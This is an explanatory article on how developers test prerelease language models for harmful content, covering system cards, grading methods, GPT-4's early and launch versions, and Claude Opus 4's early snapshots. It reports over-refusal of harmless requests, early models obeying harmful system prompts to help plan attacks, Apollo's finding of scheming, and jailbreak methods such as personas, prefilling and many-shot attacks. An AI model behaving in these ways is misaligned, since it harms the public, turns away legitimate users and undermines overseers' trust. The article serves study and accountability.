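# Harmful content that developers report in language models before release

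## Prerelease models and how their harmful outputs are counted

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Companies build chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude on these models. A prerelease model is any version of a model from before its public launch. Developers also use the terms early versions, snapshots and checkpoints. Before a new model is released, the developer's staff and some outside testers ask it for content it should not produce, such as encouragement to self-harm, hateful or violent writing, help in planning an attack, or directions to illegal material, and count how often it produces it. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, publish many of these counts.

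Developers usually publish the figure as a percentage or a decimal a little below 1. It is easy to misread because its meaning depends on which version of the model the testers questioned, which protections they had switched off, how hard the questions were and who judged the answers.

### From predicting text to declining requests

Developers first train a language model only to predict the next piece of text, adjusting it on an enormous body of text so that its predictions improve. They call this stage pretraining. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) lists public web pages, public and private datasets, and text generated by other models as training data for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two September 2026 releases that share one underlying model. A pretrained model has learned much of what was in its training text, including the harmful parts, but it makes a poor assistant. It may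 continue a user's question with a second question instead of an answer, because lists of questions are common on the web.

Next the developer trains the model to follow instructions, using examples of good answers and rewarding the kinds of answer that people prefer. The model will now do more or less whatever the user asks. The developer then rewards it for refusing or steering away from requests that break the usage policy, which is the company's rules on what people may use its models for and what the models may produce. For years, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), this training taught models to help fully if the policy allowed the request and to refuse outright if it did not. OpenAI has since moved to safe completions, which are answers that help as far as they safely can. Developers often mix the last two kinds of training, so the order given here is simplified, but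 it explains why a version from the middle of the process is worth testing.

When a finished chatbot refuses to help plan an attack, testers don't learn how useful its help would have been. So they also test a helpful-only model, a version trained to follow instructions but not to decline harmful ones. Anthropic used one to measure how well Mythos 5.1 could run an online influence campaign. It also uses a helpful-only model as an automated attacker, which plays the part of a human red teamer, someone who deliberately tries to make a model misbehave. A harmful answer from a helpful-only model is unsurprising and is evidence of what the model can do, but it counts as a fault if it comes from the version about to launch. Most of the scores in Anthropic's card come from the final snapshot, so a "before release" result often describes the finished model.

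### System cards

These results usually appear in a system card, a report on a model's tests, risks and safeguards that the developer publishes with the model. OpenAI describes its card for GPT-5.6 as a detailed account of its work to understand and reduce the model's risks before deployment. Cards cover far more than harmful content. Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1 has more than 200 pages, 18 of which cover harmful requests, child safety, mental health and political bias. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) also has separate parts on biology, cybersecurity and the possibility of AI improving itself.

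The developer writes the card and the usage policy, picks the prompts, runs most of the tests and decides which results to print. Outside evaluators take part, but companies mostly assess their own models. They do sometimes correct their published results. The change log in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) records that the company revised its figures on a health test nineteen days after release because it had run the test with the wrong configuration.

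### The model and the safeguards around it

A model's learned refusals are part of the model itself, but companies also add system-level safeguards outside it. OpenAI lists its layers as trained refusals, then classifiers, then offline detection and efforts to disrupt threats, which include banning accounts. A classifier is a separate program that labels text as harmful or harmless. Anthropic describes its biology classifiers as smaller AI systems that look for a forbidden request or a harmful output. When one of them flags a request to Anthropic's Fable 5 model, the system passes the request to Opus 5, a less capable model. Anthropic decided to accept that some people with legitimate questions would also get the weaker model.

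The two layers can behave very differently. The *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), by the biosecurity group SecureBio, compares several versions of one OpenAI checkpoint that differed only in their safeguards. In a test about evading screening, an early version with the biological classifiers off rarely refused requests, while versions with the full production safeguards refused every one. SecureBio told OpenAI, which supplied an updated version that also refused every request, and the model went public on 17 November. Testers with access only to the full product would have seen every request refused and missed the underlying weakness.

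Most published scores for harmful content describe the model without its system-level safeguards. *GPT-5.6* (2026), OpenAI's card for an August update to ChatGPT, explains that the company leaves them out because it wants the model's underlying behaviour to be good enough by itself. Anthropic also leaves out its real-time checks and later monitoring. If a model scores 95%, fewer than 5% of such requests might end with a harmful answer on a user's screen, because a classifier might stop some of them. Readers cannot work out from the score how many it would stop.

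System prompts fall somewhere between the two layers. A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that a company deploying the model places before the user's messages. It leaves the model unaltered but can change its behaviour considerably. Anthropic therefore reports many results twice, once through the API (the channel other companies' software uses to reach the model) with no system prompt, and once on its own site, claude.ai, with the prompt that ordinary users get.

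### How testers make a score

Testers need a set of prompts and a written policy that defines what counts as harmful. They give the model each prompt and record its answer. A grader, usually another language model called an autograder, marks each answer as a pass or a fail under the policy, and the score is the share of passes. People review some of the results. At Anthropic, policy experts read transcripts in each subject area alongside the scores.

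Automated graders make mistakes. When GPT-5.2 Instant did worse than its predecessor on one test, OpenAI traced some of the recorded errors to the grader. Pass-or-fail grading also doesn't record severity. In 2025 a GPT-5 model scored worse than the older GPT-4o on sexually exploitative content, but OpenAI researchers who read the outputs found that they broke the policy only mildly. Grading also varies in strictness. Anthropic deliberately grades responses to single requests conservatively, and has marked down answers for including procedural detail even though they discouraged drug use.

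OpenAI's main score for harmful content is not_unsafe, the share of responses that do not break its content policy. The grader checks only for violations, so a curt refusal and a thoughtful, useful answer both pass. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI instead reports a "safe completion rate", which covers the model's actions as well as its words.

Anthropic's nearest equivalent is the harmless response rate, the share of harmful requests that the model answered without furthering the harm. The test is single-turn, with one message and one answer, and its prompts cover 16 policy areas in seven languages.

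Multi-turn tests run over several exchanges, since a person can gradually lead a model towards something it would have refused at first. At Anthropic, policy experts describe an imaginary user, including the user's aims and tactics, and a second Claude model writes that user's messages, responding to the tested model's output. The appropriate response rate is the share of whole conversations in which the tested model behaved properly throughout. Each risk area has its own marking scheme, and Anthropic warns against comparing scores between areas.

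OpenAI also runs conversations with simulated users, but it counts differently. Its GPT-5.6 card gives the share of the model's individual messages that comply with policy. If a model gives ten answers in each of twenty conversations, and one bad answer in each of four of them, then 98% of its messages comply (196 of 200), but only 80% of its conversations are free of bad answers (16 of 20). The same behaviour can therefore produce very different figures, which is one reason to be careful when comparing companies' results.

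Recent models passed nearly everything in OpenAI's older test sets, so the scores no longer showed which model was better. The company therefore built its Production Benchmarks around cases that earlier models had handled badly. These benchmarks contain difficult conversations representative of real use, many with several turns. The grader usually judges only the model's final response in these fixed conversations, but it judges every response in simulated ones.

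Jailbreak tests are even harsher. A jailbreak is a prompt written to get around a model's training to refuse harmful requests. In the hardest version of OpenAI's test, an automated attacker makes a set number of attempts, adjusting its approach as it goes, and the model succeeds only if it withstands all of them. If a model had a 99% chance of resisting each attempt, independent of the others, it would withstand all 100 of 100 attempts only about 37% of the time (0.99^100).

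Small changes in any of these scores may be due to chance. Anthropic's test for influence operations, which are covert campaigns to sway opinion, has 16 scenarios with ten conversations each, so a different result in one conversation changes the score by 0.6 of a percentage point. When a model scores worse than an earlier one on the same test, developers call it a regression, and careful developers check whether the difference is larger than chance would produce. OpenAI did this for GPT-5 and attributed several regressions to chance, but not the one for threatening hate speech. Scores also depend on the model's settings. OpenAI ran the August GPT-5.6 models through its harmful-content tests at their lowest reasoning setting, where they do the least work before answering, because most people use them that way, but it used the highest setting for tests of ability.

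### Why one score is not enough

Suppose testers write 100 harmful prompts and 100 harmless ones on sensitive subjects, such as a nurse asking about the signs of an overdose or a student asking how a genocide began. They give both sets to three hypothetical models.

| Invented model | Harmful prompts: harmless response rate | Harmless prompts: over-refusal rate |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses everything | 100% | 100% |
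| Answers everything in full | 0% | 0% |
| Uses some judgement | 95% | 2% |

Over-refusal means declining a harmless request. The model that refuses everything has a perfect score on the harmful set, and by that measure alone it is the safest of the three. But it also turned away 100 people with harmless requests, including the nurse and the student. A developer that published only the first column could improve its figures by making its model refuse more often, even if that made the product worse.

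Real models show a milder form of the same trade-off. In tests of Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic found that moving from the bare API to claude.ai, with its system prompt, raised the harmless response rate from 96.67% to 99.20% but also raised over-refusal from 0.59% to 1.54%. These percentages don't show whether the change was worthwhile, because they don't measure how bad the prevented answers were or how much the refused users needed theirs. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI plots safety against helpfulness on one chart, and counts needless or judgemental caveats against a model as well as refusals.

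### Test failures and ordinary use

A model's failure rate on hard test prompts does not measure how often it fails in ordinary use. For example, OpenAI chose the conversations in its Production Benchmarks because models had trouble with them, and it warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic.

Suppose a model fails on 8 of 100 hard prompts. If one real conversation in 10,000 is as hard as those prompts, and the model never fails on the rest, then it fails in 8 conversations per million. That rate is far below 8%, but it still means 800 harmful answers in every hundred million conversations, so a small rate in a popular product can still affect many people. Estimating the real failure rate from the test result requires knowing what share of real conversations resemble the test, which a benchmark score does not include.

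Developers can measure live use directly by giving a new model to some users and sampling its answers. The results sometimes agree with those of offline tests. When OpenAI tested GPT-5 for sycophancy, which means flattering users or agreeing with them too readily, the main model scored about 64% lower than GPT-4o on a fixed set of messages. In early live trials, sycophancy fell by 69% for free users and 75% for paying users. The two methods disagreed for GPT-5.6 Sol in August 2026. The model did significantly worse than its predecessor in simulated conversations about self-harm, but OpenAI saw no increase in bad responses during live trials. The company released the model and said it would investigate the mismatch.

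## GPT-4 in 2022 and 2023: the five kinds of harmful content OpenAI listed

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it on 14 March 2023, after six months of safety testing and retraining. The *GPT-4 System Card*, published with the model, shows harmful answers from an early version next to the released model's answers to the same requests.

The early version, GPT-4-early, had learned to follow instructions but had few safeguards. GPT-4-launch, the version the public received, had gone through further training to make it more helpful and less harmful. OpenAI found that people who deliberately probed GPT-4-early could get five kinds of harmful content from it:

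- advice on self-harm, or encouragement to do it
- graphic material, whether erotic or violent
- content that harasses, demeans or expresses hatred
- content that would help someone plan an attack or other violence
- directions for finding illegal content

*The crash test dummies for new AI models*, a Sherwood News article from autumn 2024, applies almost the same list to prerelease models in general. OpenAI's claim was only about what one early version of GPT-4 would write for someone trying to make it misbehave.

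GPT-4-early was close to what developers now call a helpful-only model, though OpenAI found that it refused some innocent requests. The company decided against testing the model as it was straight after pretraining, because the outside experts had found that version hard to prompt into the behaviour they were looking for.

### Earlier categories and earlier red teams

OpenAI already had a scheme for sorting harmful text. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes the classifier behind the company's moderation service, which other developers can use to screen text. Its five main categories are sexual content, hateful content, violence, self-harm and harassment. Some of these are divided into levels. For example, sexual content involving minors is separate from erotica, and medical or educational material about sex is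 acceptable.

These categories cover most of the first three entries on the GPT-4 list, but none corresponds directly to the entries on planning attacks and finding illegal content. Markov and colleagues were mainly classifying what a text depicts or expresses, whereas directions can be politely worded and still be harmful because of what a reader can do with them.

The same researchers found that 0.04% of a sample of user prompts involved self-harm and 0.017% included hateful content with threats. A developer would therefore have to read about 250,000 ordinary prompts to find 100 about self-harm. Red teaming finds such material much faster because the testers write the difficult prompts themselves.

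*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes an earlier test at Anthropic, in which 324 crowdworkers made 38,961 attempts to get harmful answers from a range of models. Reviewers labelled a sample of the conversations, choosing up to two of 20 topics for each. Discrimination, hate speech and violence were among the most common topics, while self-harm came up less often. The label "Other" was also common, which suggested to the researchers that no fixed list would cover every kind of harm.

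Two of the difficulties that Ganguli and colleagues reported are relevant to GPT-4. Reviewers often disagreed about whether an attack had succeeded. Agreement among the reviewers and original attackers was 0.32 on a five-point scale and 0.49 when the ratings were reduced to success or failure, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Crowdworkers also asked about subjects such as explosives and illegal drugs, where telling a dangerous answer from a useless one takes specialist knowledge. The researchers suggested bringing in organisations with that expertise.

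### The outside experts

For GPT-4, OpenAI recruited specialists from the start, bringing in more than 50 people from August 2022 onward. Their fields included chemistry, biological and nuclear risk, cybersecurity, disinformation, law, education and healthcare. They tested GPT-4-early and later versions that had some of the new safeguards. OpenAI ran the testing in rounds, starting with the areas it thought riskiest and testing again as it added protections.

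For *OpenAI's red team*, a Financial Times report, Murgia (2023) interviewed more than a dozen of these testers. Each expert spent between 10 and 40 hours on the model over several months, and most of those interviewed were paid about $100 an hour. A team of 50 would have spent between 500 and 2,000 hours in total, far less time than the public spends using a popular chatbot after release.

Paul Röttger, a researcher on online hate speech, concentrated on harmful content. He described how he tested the model to Smith (2023), in *'The risk surface is massive'*. He would ask for such things as extremist recruitment material, advice on self-harm or a graphically violent passage, and report any harmful answer to OpenAI. After the company had worked on the problem, he would try the same prompt again, and the model would refuse. He found it harder to decide where the limits should be, particularly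 for content that is awful but legal. A private company was setting those limits with little outside supervision.

Retesting a prompt shows whether the developer has fixed the model's answer to it, but is weaker evidence of how the model answers other wordings of the same request. This is one reason OpenAI also built automated tests, which used sets of prompts designed to draw out hate speech, self-harm advice and advice on wrongdoing. Classifiers and people judged the answers. OpenAI could run the tests on successive checkpoints to see whether the model was improving.

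Most of the experts who tested the model had ties to English-speaking Western countries, and OpenAI acknowledged that its recruitment probably favoured the risks that academics and AI companies already worried about. Boru Gollo, a lawyer in Nairobi and the only African tester according to Murgia, found that the model gave prejudiced answers about particular groups. Testers usually signed non-disclosure agreements covering some details of the weaknesses they saw, as Sherwood News reported, so the public record consists mainly of OpenAI's account and a few interviews.

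### What the two versions wrote

OpenAI warned that it had cherry-picked the examples in the card to illustrate particular harms. They show that GPT-4-early could produce such answers, but not how often it did. OpenAI also didn't sort the examples under the five headings, and some fit more than one.

Two of the examples concern self-harm. One user asked how to conceal self-injury and another asked about methods of suicide. GPT-4-early began both replies by advising against it and recommending professional help, but then supplied the information. GPT-4-launch gave the two users identical replies. It expressed sympathy, said it could not provide the help they needed, and encouraged them to talk to a mental health professional or someone they trusted.

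The examples cover graphic material least well. None is a plain request for erotica. The closest is a request for an explicit letter threatening sexual violence. GPT-4-early wrote the letter in full, while GPT-4-launch declined. The letter is also harassment, so it fits equally well under the next heading.

In one example of hateful content, a user asked for an antisemitic statement worded so that Twitter would not remove it. GPT-4-early suggested several, using euphemism and coded language. In another example, a user asked for party jokes about a disabled Muslim man. GPT-4-early wrote demeaning ones, while GPT-4-launch declined and offered to help with friendly jokes.

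The examples about planning violence include a question about killing as many people as possible on a tiny budget and a request to improve a plan for disguising a murder as an accident. GPT-4-early answered both, but GPT-4-launch refused them. In a third example, GPT-4-early gave steps for making a dangerous chemical, and OpenAI removed those steps from the published card.

Some of GPT-4-early's ideas for mass killing were far-fetched, so its willingness to answer doesn't show that its answers were useful. A separate part of the card, on nuclear, radiological, biological and chemical weapons, gives better evidence of usefulness. Testers put the same questions to GPT-4 and to ordinary search engines. GPT-4 shortened the research, in some cases by several hours, without making it less accurate. But its answers were often too vague or impractical to use, and long ones were more likely to contain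 errors. OpenAI concluded that the model could save a would-be weapon maker time, but that access to it was not enough to build a weapon.

OpenAI reported that its testers could not get GPT-4 to engineer new biochemical substances, but Andrew White, a chemical engineer on the testing team, told Murgia that he had used the model to suggest an entirely new nerve agent. White had connected it to scientific papers and a directory of chemical manufacturers, which may explain the difference. If so, testing the model alone would have understated what a skilled user could do with it.

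The example for illegal content concerns illegal goods. A user looking for websites that sell unlicensed guns wrote the prompt as a page from an online forum, with the answer already begun. GPT-4-early continued the answer and named sites, much as a model with only pretraining would. GPT-4-launch dropped the forum format, refused, and recommended following the law on firearm sales.

OpenAI's second caveat was that its assessment did not consider the context in which people would use the content. A death threat is alarming from a children's chatbot but may be unremarkable in a crime novel. The company tried to deal with this by concentrating on content that could do harm in any setting. This works fairly well for instructions on making a dangerous chemical, but less well for graphic violence, which novelists and reporters have good reasons to describe. OpenAI also recognised that labelling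 text as harmful can itself do damage. For example, a biased classifier might flag a love story with queer characters but pass a similar one about a heterosexual couple.

### How OpenAI changed the model

OpenAI's first remedy, before pretraining, was to remove documents from the training data that were likely to contain inappropriate erotic text, which it found with classifiers and a list of words. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI*, a scorecard on how much the company disclosed about GPT-4, gives it credit for describing this filter, although the company withheld most other details of the data. The system card describes no similar filter for hateful text or for material on weapons, so the other harmful content on the list depended on later training.

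In that later training, human trainers first wrote examples of good answers, and GPT-4 learned to imitate them. Trainers also ranked several answers to the same prompt from best to worst. OpenAI used the rankings to train a reward model, a second model that predicts how highly a person would rate an answer. GPT-4 then produced answers, the reward model scored each one, and GPT-4 was adjusted to produce answers that scored higher. This process is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Because OpenAI told the trainers to favour refusals for certain kinds of request, the reward model learned to score those refusals higher.

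When the instructions to trainers were vague, models trained with this method still sometimes gave harmful advice, such as how to commit a crime, and sometimes refused harmless requests or hedged too much. OpenAI built what it called rule-based reward models to provide a more precise signal.

A rule-based reward model is GPT-4 acting as a classifier. It receives an answer, sometimes the prompt that led to it, and a human-written rubric in the form of a multiple-choice question. In a simple version, it labels the answer as a refusal in the right style, a refusal in the wrong style, disallowed content, or a safe answer that does not refuse. Training uses this label to reward GPT-4 for refusing harmful requests and for answering prompts known to be safe.

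OpenAI had to balance this reward against the one from human rankings, because the two could conflict. In an invented example, the reward model has learned that people like thorough answers, so it gives 0.8 to a detailed harmful answer but only 0.3 to a refusal. The rule-based classifier gives the harmful answer −1 and the refusal +1. If training adds the classifier's score with a weight *w*, the refusal scores higher only when 0.3 + *w* is greater than 0.8 − *w*, so *w* must be above 0.25. OpenAI calculated weights to overcome unwanted preferences in the reward model and rewrote some of the conflicting ranking data. It also added artificial examples of the refusals it wanted. Reinforcement learning can only reward answers that the model produces, so it helps to train the model on the right sort of refusal first.

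The full rubric for refusals has 18 options and sets detailed standards for how to refuse. An answer counts as only a partial refusal if it criticises the user, evades the question, or refuses and then helps anyway. For people in distress, the rubric describes a reply that acknowledges their feelings and encourages them to seek help, without naming a specific service or telephone number. GPT-4-launch's replies to the two self-harm questions closely fit this description, and they are identical, as one would expect when one narrow form of answer is rewarded.

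To limit how often GPT-4 refused harmless requests, OpenAI had its models rewrite harmful prompts so that they no longer asked for anything disallowed but stayed as close as possible to the originals. The rule-based reward models then checked that GPT-4 was not refusing the rewritten prompts. A model trained on both versions can't do well by refusing every prompt that contains an alarming word, because the word appears in both and only one should be refused.

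OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) includes an example of over-refusal that the company fixed. When asked where to buy cheap cigarettes, an early version of GPT-4 refused to answer, apparently treating cigarettes as an illegal or harmful product. A later version listed several places to look and included a warning about smoking.

OpenAI asked workers to try to get around the model's refusals, and trained the model on their rankings of its answers. This made the model more resistant to jailbreaks, but not immune. OpenAI also used the experts' work in training. For instance, after the experts obtained instructions for dangerous chemicals, the company collected more data to teach the model to refuse such requests.

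### The figures at launch

OpenAI published three main results, each with GPT-3.5, the previous generation, as the baseline.

| Measure | Result for GPT-4 |
|---|---|
| Responding to requests for disallowed content | 82% less than GPT-3.5 |
| Answering sensitive requests in line with policy | 29% more often than GPT-3.5 |
| Toxic output on RealToxicityPrompts | 0.73%, against 6.48% for GPT-3.5 |

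The 82% is a reduction relative to an older model, not the share of harmful requests that GPT-4 refused. If the older model answered half of the requests, GPT-4 would answer 9%, and if the older model answered a tenth, GPT-4 would answer 1.8%. The prompts were also deliberately difficult.

The second result covers subjects such as medical advice and self-harm, where a flat refusal is often wrong and the standard for a good answer depends heavily on the policy. One of OpenAI's rubrics for medical and legal questions required a disclaimer of expertise, tentative wording and a suggestion to consult a professional. In the card's example, a reply telling someone to report an illness to the local health department failed because it gave direct orders and had no disclaimer. If OpenAI scored the launch test in the same way, some of the 29% reflects added disclaimers and softer wording as well as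 safer answers.

RealToxicityPrompts is a public set of 100,000 sentence fragments from the web. Testers ask a model to continue them and count how often the continuation is toxic. GPT-4's rate was about a ninth of GPT-3.5's. The test mainly covers abusive and hateful language, and has little bearing on whether a model will help to plan an attack. It is also a fairly mild test. Anthropic had earlier found that its models' continuations were less toxic when the prompt began with example conversations showing a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. When Ganguli and colleagues tried the same kind of prompt against human red teamers, it made no discernible difference. They suggested that the test's fragments may be less adversarial than a conversation with someone trying to cause trouble.

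None of the three results compares GPT-4-launch with GPT-4-early. The gains over GPT-3.5 reflect both the new safety training and every other difference between the two generations. Only the hand-picked examples show the effect of the training alone. The main figures also combine all kinds of disallowed content, so GPT-4 could have done worse on one kind than on the others without readers knowing. OpenAI has since published separate scores for each category.

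OpenAI had some evidence that making GPT-4 safer had not made it less useful. In a company comparison, people preferred GPT-4's answers to GPT-3.5's on 70.2% of 5,214 user prompts. But according to the technical report, OpenAI had first removed prompts with disallowed or sensitive content. Over-refusal is most likely on those prompts, so the comparison can't show whether GPT-4 had become too cautious about them.

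### What still failed at launch

The clearest failure is in the card's examples, where a user asked GPT-4-launch for an antisemitic statement that Twitter would not remove, and it wrote a single formal sentence expressing dislike of Jews. This was milder than GPT-4-early's suggestions, but the milder wording arguably served the request because it was more likely to get past moderators. OpenAI cited this answer as evidence that risks remained.

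In another case, a user asked for a program to calculate people's attractiveness from their race and gender. GPT-4-launch warned that the subject was subjective and controversial, then wrote the code. OpenAI observed that such caveats may do little to discourage misuse. GPT-4-early's replies about self-harm also gave a warning, followed by what the user had requested.

Personas were a more general weakness. In one test, a system message (OpenAI's name for a system prompt) gave the model a misogynist's opinions, supposedly for an academic purpose. When the user asked what it thought of women, GPT-4-launch answered in character. OpenAI described this kind of attack as one of the most effective ways to break the model at the time. In a second example, which had no system message, a user got the model to add a reply from an invented character. The model refused in its own voice, then wrote a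 racist list in the character's voice.

Anthropic's staff had already used role-play attacks in 2022. Ganguli and colleagues reported that one of the company's safety-trained models produced offensive material when staff asked it to play a malevolent character. Nathan Labenz, who tested GPT-4-early, told Sherwood News that when he posed as an extremist opposed to AI, the model suggested assassinating leaders in the field and named them. He compared that version to a car without seat belts, which would be needlessly dangerous but is not on the road. The comparison fits much of what GPT-4-early wrote, but the persona attacks in the card worked on the model that OpenAI released. In 2025, early versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 had similar trouble with harmful system prompts.

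OpenAI designed and tested the safeguards mostly in English and from an American point of view, and did not check thoroughly whether they worked in other languages. A later revision of the card adds that when GPT-4 refused an English request for an image, it sometimes accepted the same request in Morse code.

OpenAI explained that its training had changed the model's behaviour but not removed its underlying abilities. GPT-4-launch could still write most of what GPT-4-early had written if someone found a way round the refusals. The company therefore also relied on system-level safeguards, including human reviewers and escalating penalties for users who kept asking for prohibited content.

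The testers' verdicts were mixed. Maarten Sap, who studies toxic language in AI models, told Murgia that OpenAI had done well at removing overt toxicity. Lauren Kahn, who examined military uses, saw the answers become considerably safer during the months of testing. Roya Pakzad, who tested in English and Farsi, still found overt stereotypes about marginalised groups in the later versions. Aviv Ovadya said in Marketplace's *GPT-4 needs more robust testing, "red team" member says* that this kind of testing needed to go further. Heather Frase, who had tested whether GPT-4 would help with crimes, expected the risks to grow as more people used it, and proposed a public register where people could report harmful incidents after release.

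## Claude Opus 4 in 2025: early versions that helped plan attacks

In its May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, Anthropic reported that early versions of Opus 4 helped plan terrorist attacks when a system prompt called for it. Opus 4 was Anthropic's most capable model at the time. GPT-4 had been released about two years earlier, and its early version, GPT-4-early, sometimes helped plan violence in reply to a direct question.

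Anthropic was mainly looking for deception, hidden goals and similar problems, in its first broad check for them, but many of its most worrying results were cases in which the model was following instructions.

### Harmful instructions in the system prompt

The early versions consistently needed a custom system prompt to behave this way. In the card's main example, the prompt instructed an early snapshot to act as a shopping assistant for the dark web, a part of the internet that hides its users' identities, and not to moralise. When a user asked for help finding weapons-grade nuclear material, the snapshot searched for sellers, recommended one and listed the conditions of sale. The environment was simulated, so there was no real seller.

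In other simulations, early versions gave advice on improvised explosives, illegal drugs, breaking into social media accounts and terrorist attacks against major infrastructure. They also acted on requests, for example by buying stolen identities for an inexperienced user.

It is unclear how often early versions helped plan attacks, because the system card gives no rate and Anthropic's descriptions differ. In the card, Anthropic wrote that early versions "readily" took actions such as planning terrorist attacks, but in a summary on its website it called their agreement to such requests "occasional". The nearest evidence is from a related test in which the system prompt told the model to sell sham medical products through an advice app, and early snapshots complied in almost every case.

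Developers have reason to make models obey system prompts, because businesses that build products on a model need to control what it does. OpenAI (2025) describes an instruction hierarchy in which a model should give priority to built-in policies, then to the deploying company's instructions, then to the user's requests. Early versions of Opus 4 too often put the system prompt above their built-in policies.

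### How auditors found the problem

Much of Anthropic's evidence came from automated auditors, which are Claude-based agents that imitate a human tester. Staff wrote 207 starting instructions for the auditor, each to investigate a particular behaviour or try a style of attack. The auditor then worked alone. It could write a system prompt for the tested model, invent tools and their results, rewind the conversation to try a different approach, and write the start of the tested model's answer (prefilling). Anthropic usually used a helpful-only model as the auditor because other models would not readily write the harmful material that some attacks needed.

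Most conversations had 16 messages from each side. Another model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, then scored each transcript from 1 to 10 on ten scales, including how dangerous the tested model's actions were and whether it acted brazenly or only after elaborate pressure. Staff also spent at least 20 hours reading transcripts from several snapshots. Anthropic does not say whether a person or an automated auditor noticed the problem first.

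Testers needed to be able to write system prompts to find these failures. The same snapshots could have scored well on a test that sends one harmful message with no system prompt, because that test would not have created the conditions in which they failed.

An outside group, Apollo Research, tested an early snapshot for sabotage and deception. It found so much scheming that it advised Anthropic not to deploy that version, even internally. Because most of Apollo's tests told the model to pursue a goal "at any cost", Anthropic believes that obedience to harmful system prompts explains most, but not all, of this result. Apollo's tests were not rerun on the finished model. Anthropic believes, based on its own tests of similar scenarios, that the released version behaves much like other models in such situations.

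### The missing dataset and the repair

Anthropic found that it had accidentally left a dataset out of fine-tuning, the training that follows pretraining. It was the only fine-tuning dataset with harmful system prompts, so the early versions had not been trained to refuse them.

Anthropic does not think the missing dataset was the only cause, and the repair required several changes to its training methods besides restoring the data. Anthropic also trained the model on a few prompts from the automated audits. Training on test material can inflate later scores, but Anthropic expected little distortion because it had used few prompts and the auditor changes tactics when a model refuses. As a precaution, it wrote new auditor instructions that approached the same behaviour from other angles.

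The released Opus 4 very rarely followed such instructions. When it did, the attacker had usually combined a harmful system prompt with a long prefill, often repeated on every turn and containing specialist detail that most users could not supply. Users could prefill responses through the API but not on claude.ai.

Opus 4 also remained vulnerable to many-shot jailbreaks, in which the attacker supplies a long invented history of the model complying with harmful requests. It gave harmful advice in about 25% of these tests, almost exactly the same rate as earlier Claude models. It responded harmlessly to 98.43% of simple harmful requests, slightly below Sonnet 3.7's 98.96%. In most of the remaining cases, it had missed a subtle sign of the user's intent.

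### Why attack planning is hard to recognise

A request for a step in making a nerve agent is dangerous whoever sends it, so a model or classifier can learn to recognise the subject. An attack plan is harder to spot because each part of it can look ordinary. It combines the choice of a target with practical arrangements and, often, encouragement to go through with it. But people also ask when a stadium is busiest to avoid the crowds, and ask about rifles because they hunt. Refusing all such questions would deny help to people with harmless reasons for asking, so the model has to judge from the rest of the conversation what the answers are for.

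Encouragement is a different problem because it doesn't have to contain dangerous information. A model could tell an angry user that a planned attack is justified and still pass a test that checks only for instructions.

Long conversations, and ones presented as research or education, sometimes led Opus 4 to give answers that were not clearly harmless. When operating a computer, it sometimes looked for a legitimate explanation for a malicious request. Giving users the benefit of the doubt is usually right, but attackers can exploit it. OpenAI later tested GPT-6 Astra specifically for hidden violent intent.

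The Guardian's *ChatGPT offered bomb recipes and hacking tips during safety tests* (2025) describes a conversation in which a tester asked an OpenAI model about weaknesses at sporting events, supposedly for security planning. The model first gave general categories of attack, but when the tester pressed for more, it covered particular arenas, timing, explosives, weapons and escape routes, and gave advice on overcoming moral inhibitions.

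### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

That conversation came from an exercise in June and July 2025 in which OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's released models. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, and Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and two reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, which do more work before they answer. Both companies relaxed some of their system-level safeguards for the tests.

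Anthropic again used automated auditors, which held thousands of simulated conversations. According to *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, a summary of Anthropic's report, another agent carried out 50 open-ended investigations of each model, with about 100 turns per investigation. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were much more willing to cooperate with simulated misuse than o3 or the Claude models, giving detailed help with drug synthesis, biological weapons and terrorist attacks, often in response to little more than a direct request. The Guardian reported that when persuasion was needed, a few retries or a flimsy excuse such as research was enough.

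Sonnet 4 was about as cautious as o3. Opus 4 resisted more than the three permissive OpenAI models but still sometimes cooperated. o3's caution also led it to refuse inappropriately in about 4% of extreme edge cases, compared with less than 1% for Sonnet 4.

OpenAI's own tests produced a different ranking. The Claude models generally did worse than both o3 and o4-mini on its jailbreak tests, so o4-mini, which had looked permissive in Anthropic's tests, looked comparatively robust in OpenAI's. The two companies were measuring different things, and a model that resists the tricks in one test set may still accept a permissive system prompt or a plausible excuse. Automated grading also affected the results. In one scenario, Claude matched o3 once OpenAI had allowed for the grader's mistakes.

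These findings are not reliable estimates of real-world harm. The scenarios were artificial, and Anthropic used Claude models to summarise and score the results, which could have introduced bias. Its testing software may also have put OpenAI's reasoning models at a disadvantage. In its report, quoted by VentureBeat, Anthropic said it wanted to know what harmful actions the models might attempt, rather than how likely they were to have the opportunity or to succeed.

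OpenAI replied that Anthropic's findings on misuse broadly matched its own priorities. It pointed to improvements in GPT-5, which it attributed partly to safe completions. GPT-5 launched after the tests, so that claim rests on OpenAI's own evaluations.

### Testing the chatbots people use

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), an advocacy group, and the broadcaster CNN tested released chatbots in November and December 2025. Their study, published in March 2026, covered ChatGPT, Google Gemini, Claude, Microsoft Copilot, Meta AI, DeepSeek, Perplexity, Snapchat's My AI, Character.AI and Replika. According to Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds*, the researchers posed as 13-year-old boys and ran 18 scenarios.

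Security Management's *For Violent Attackers, AI Chatbots Prove Dangerously Helpful* explains that the scenarios drew on real types of attack in the United States and the European Union, including school shootings, assassinations of politicians and the bombing of synagogues. The supposed user first showed an interest in violence and then asked about places to target and weapons to use, so the warning signs were already in the conversation when the practical questions arrived.

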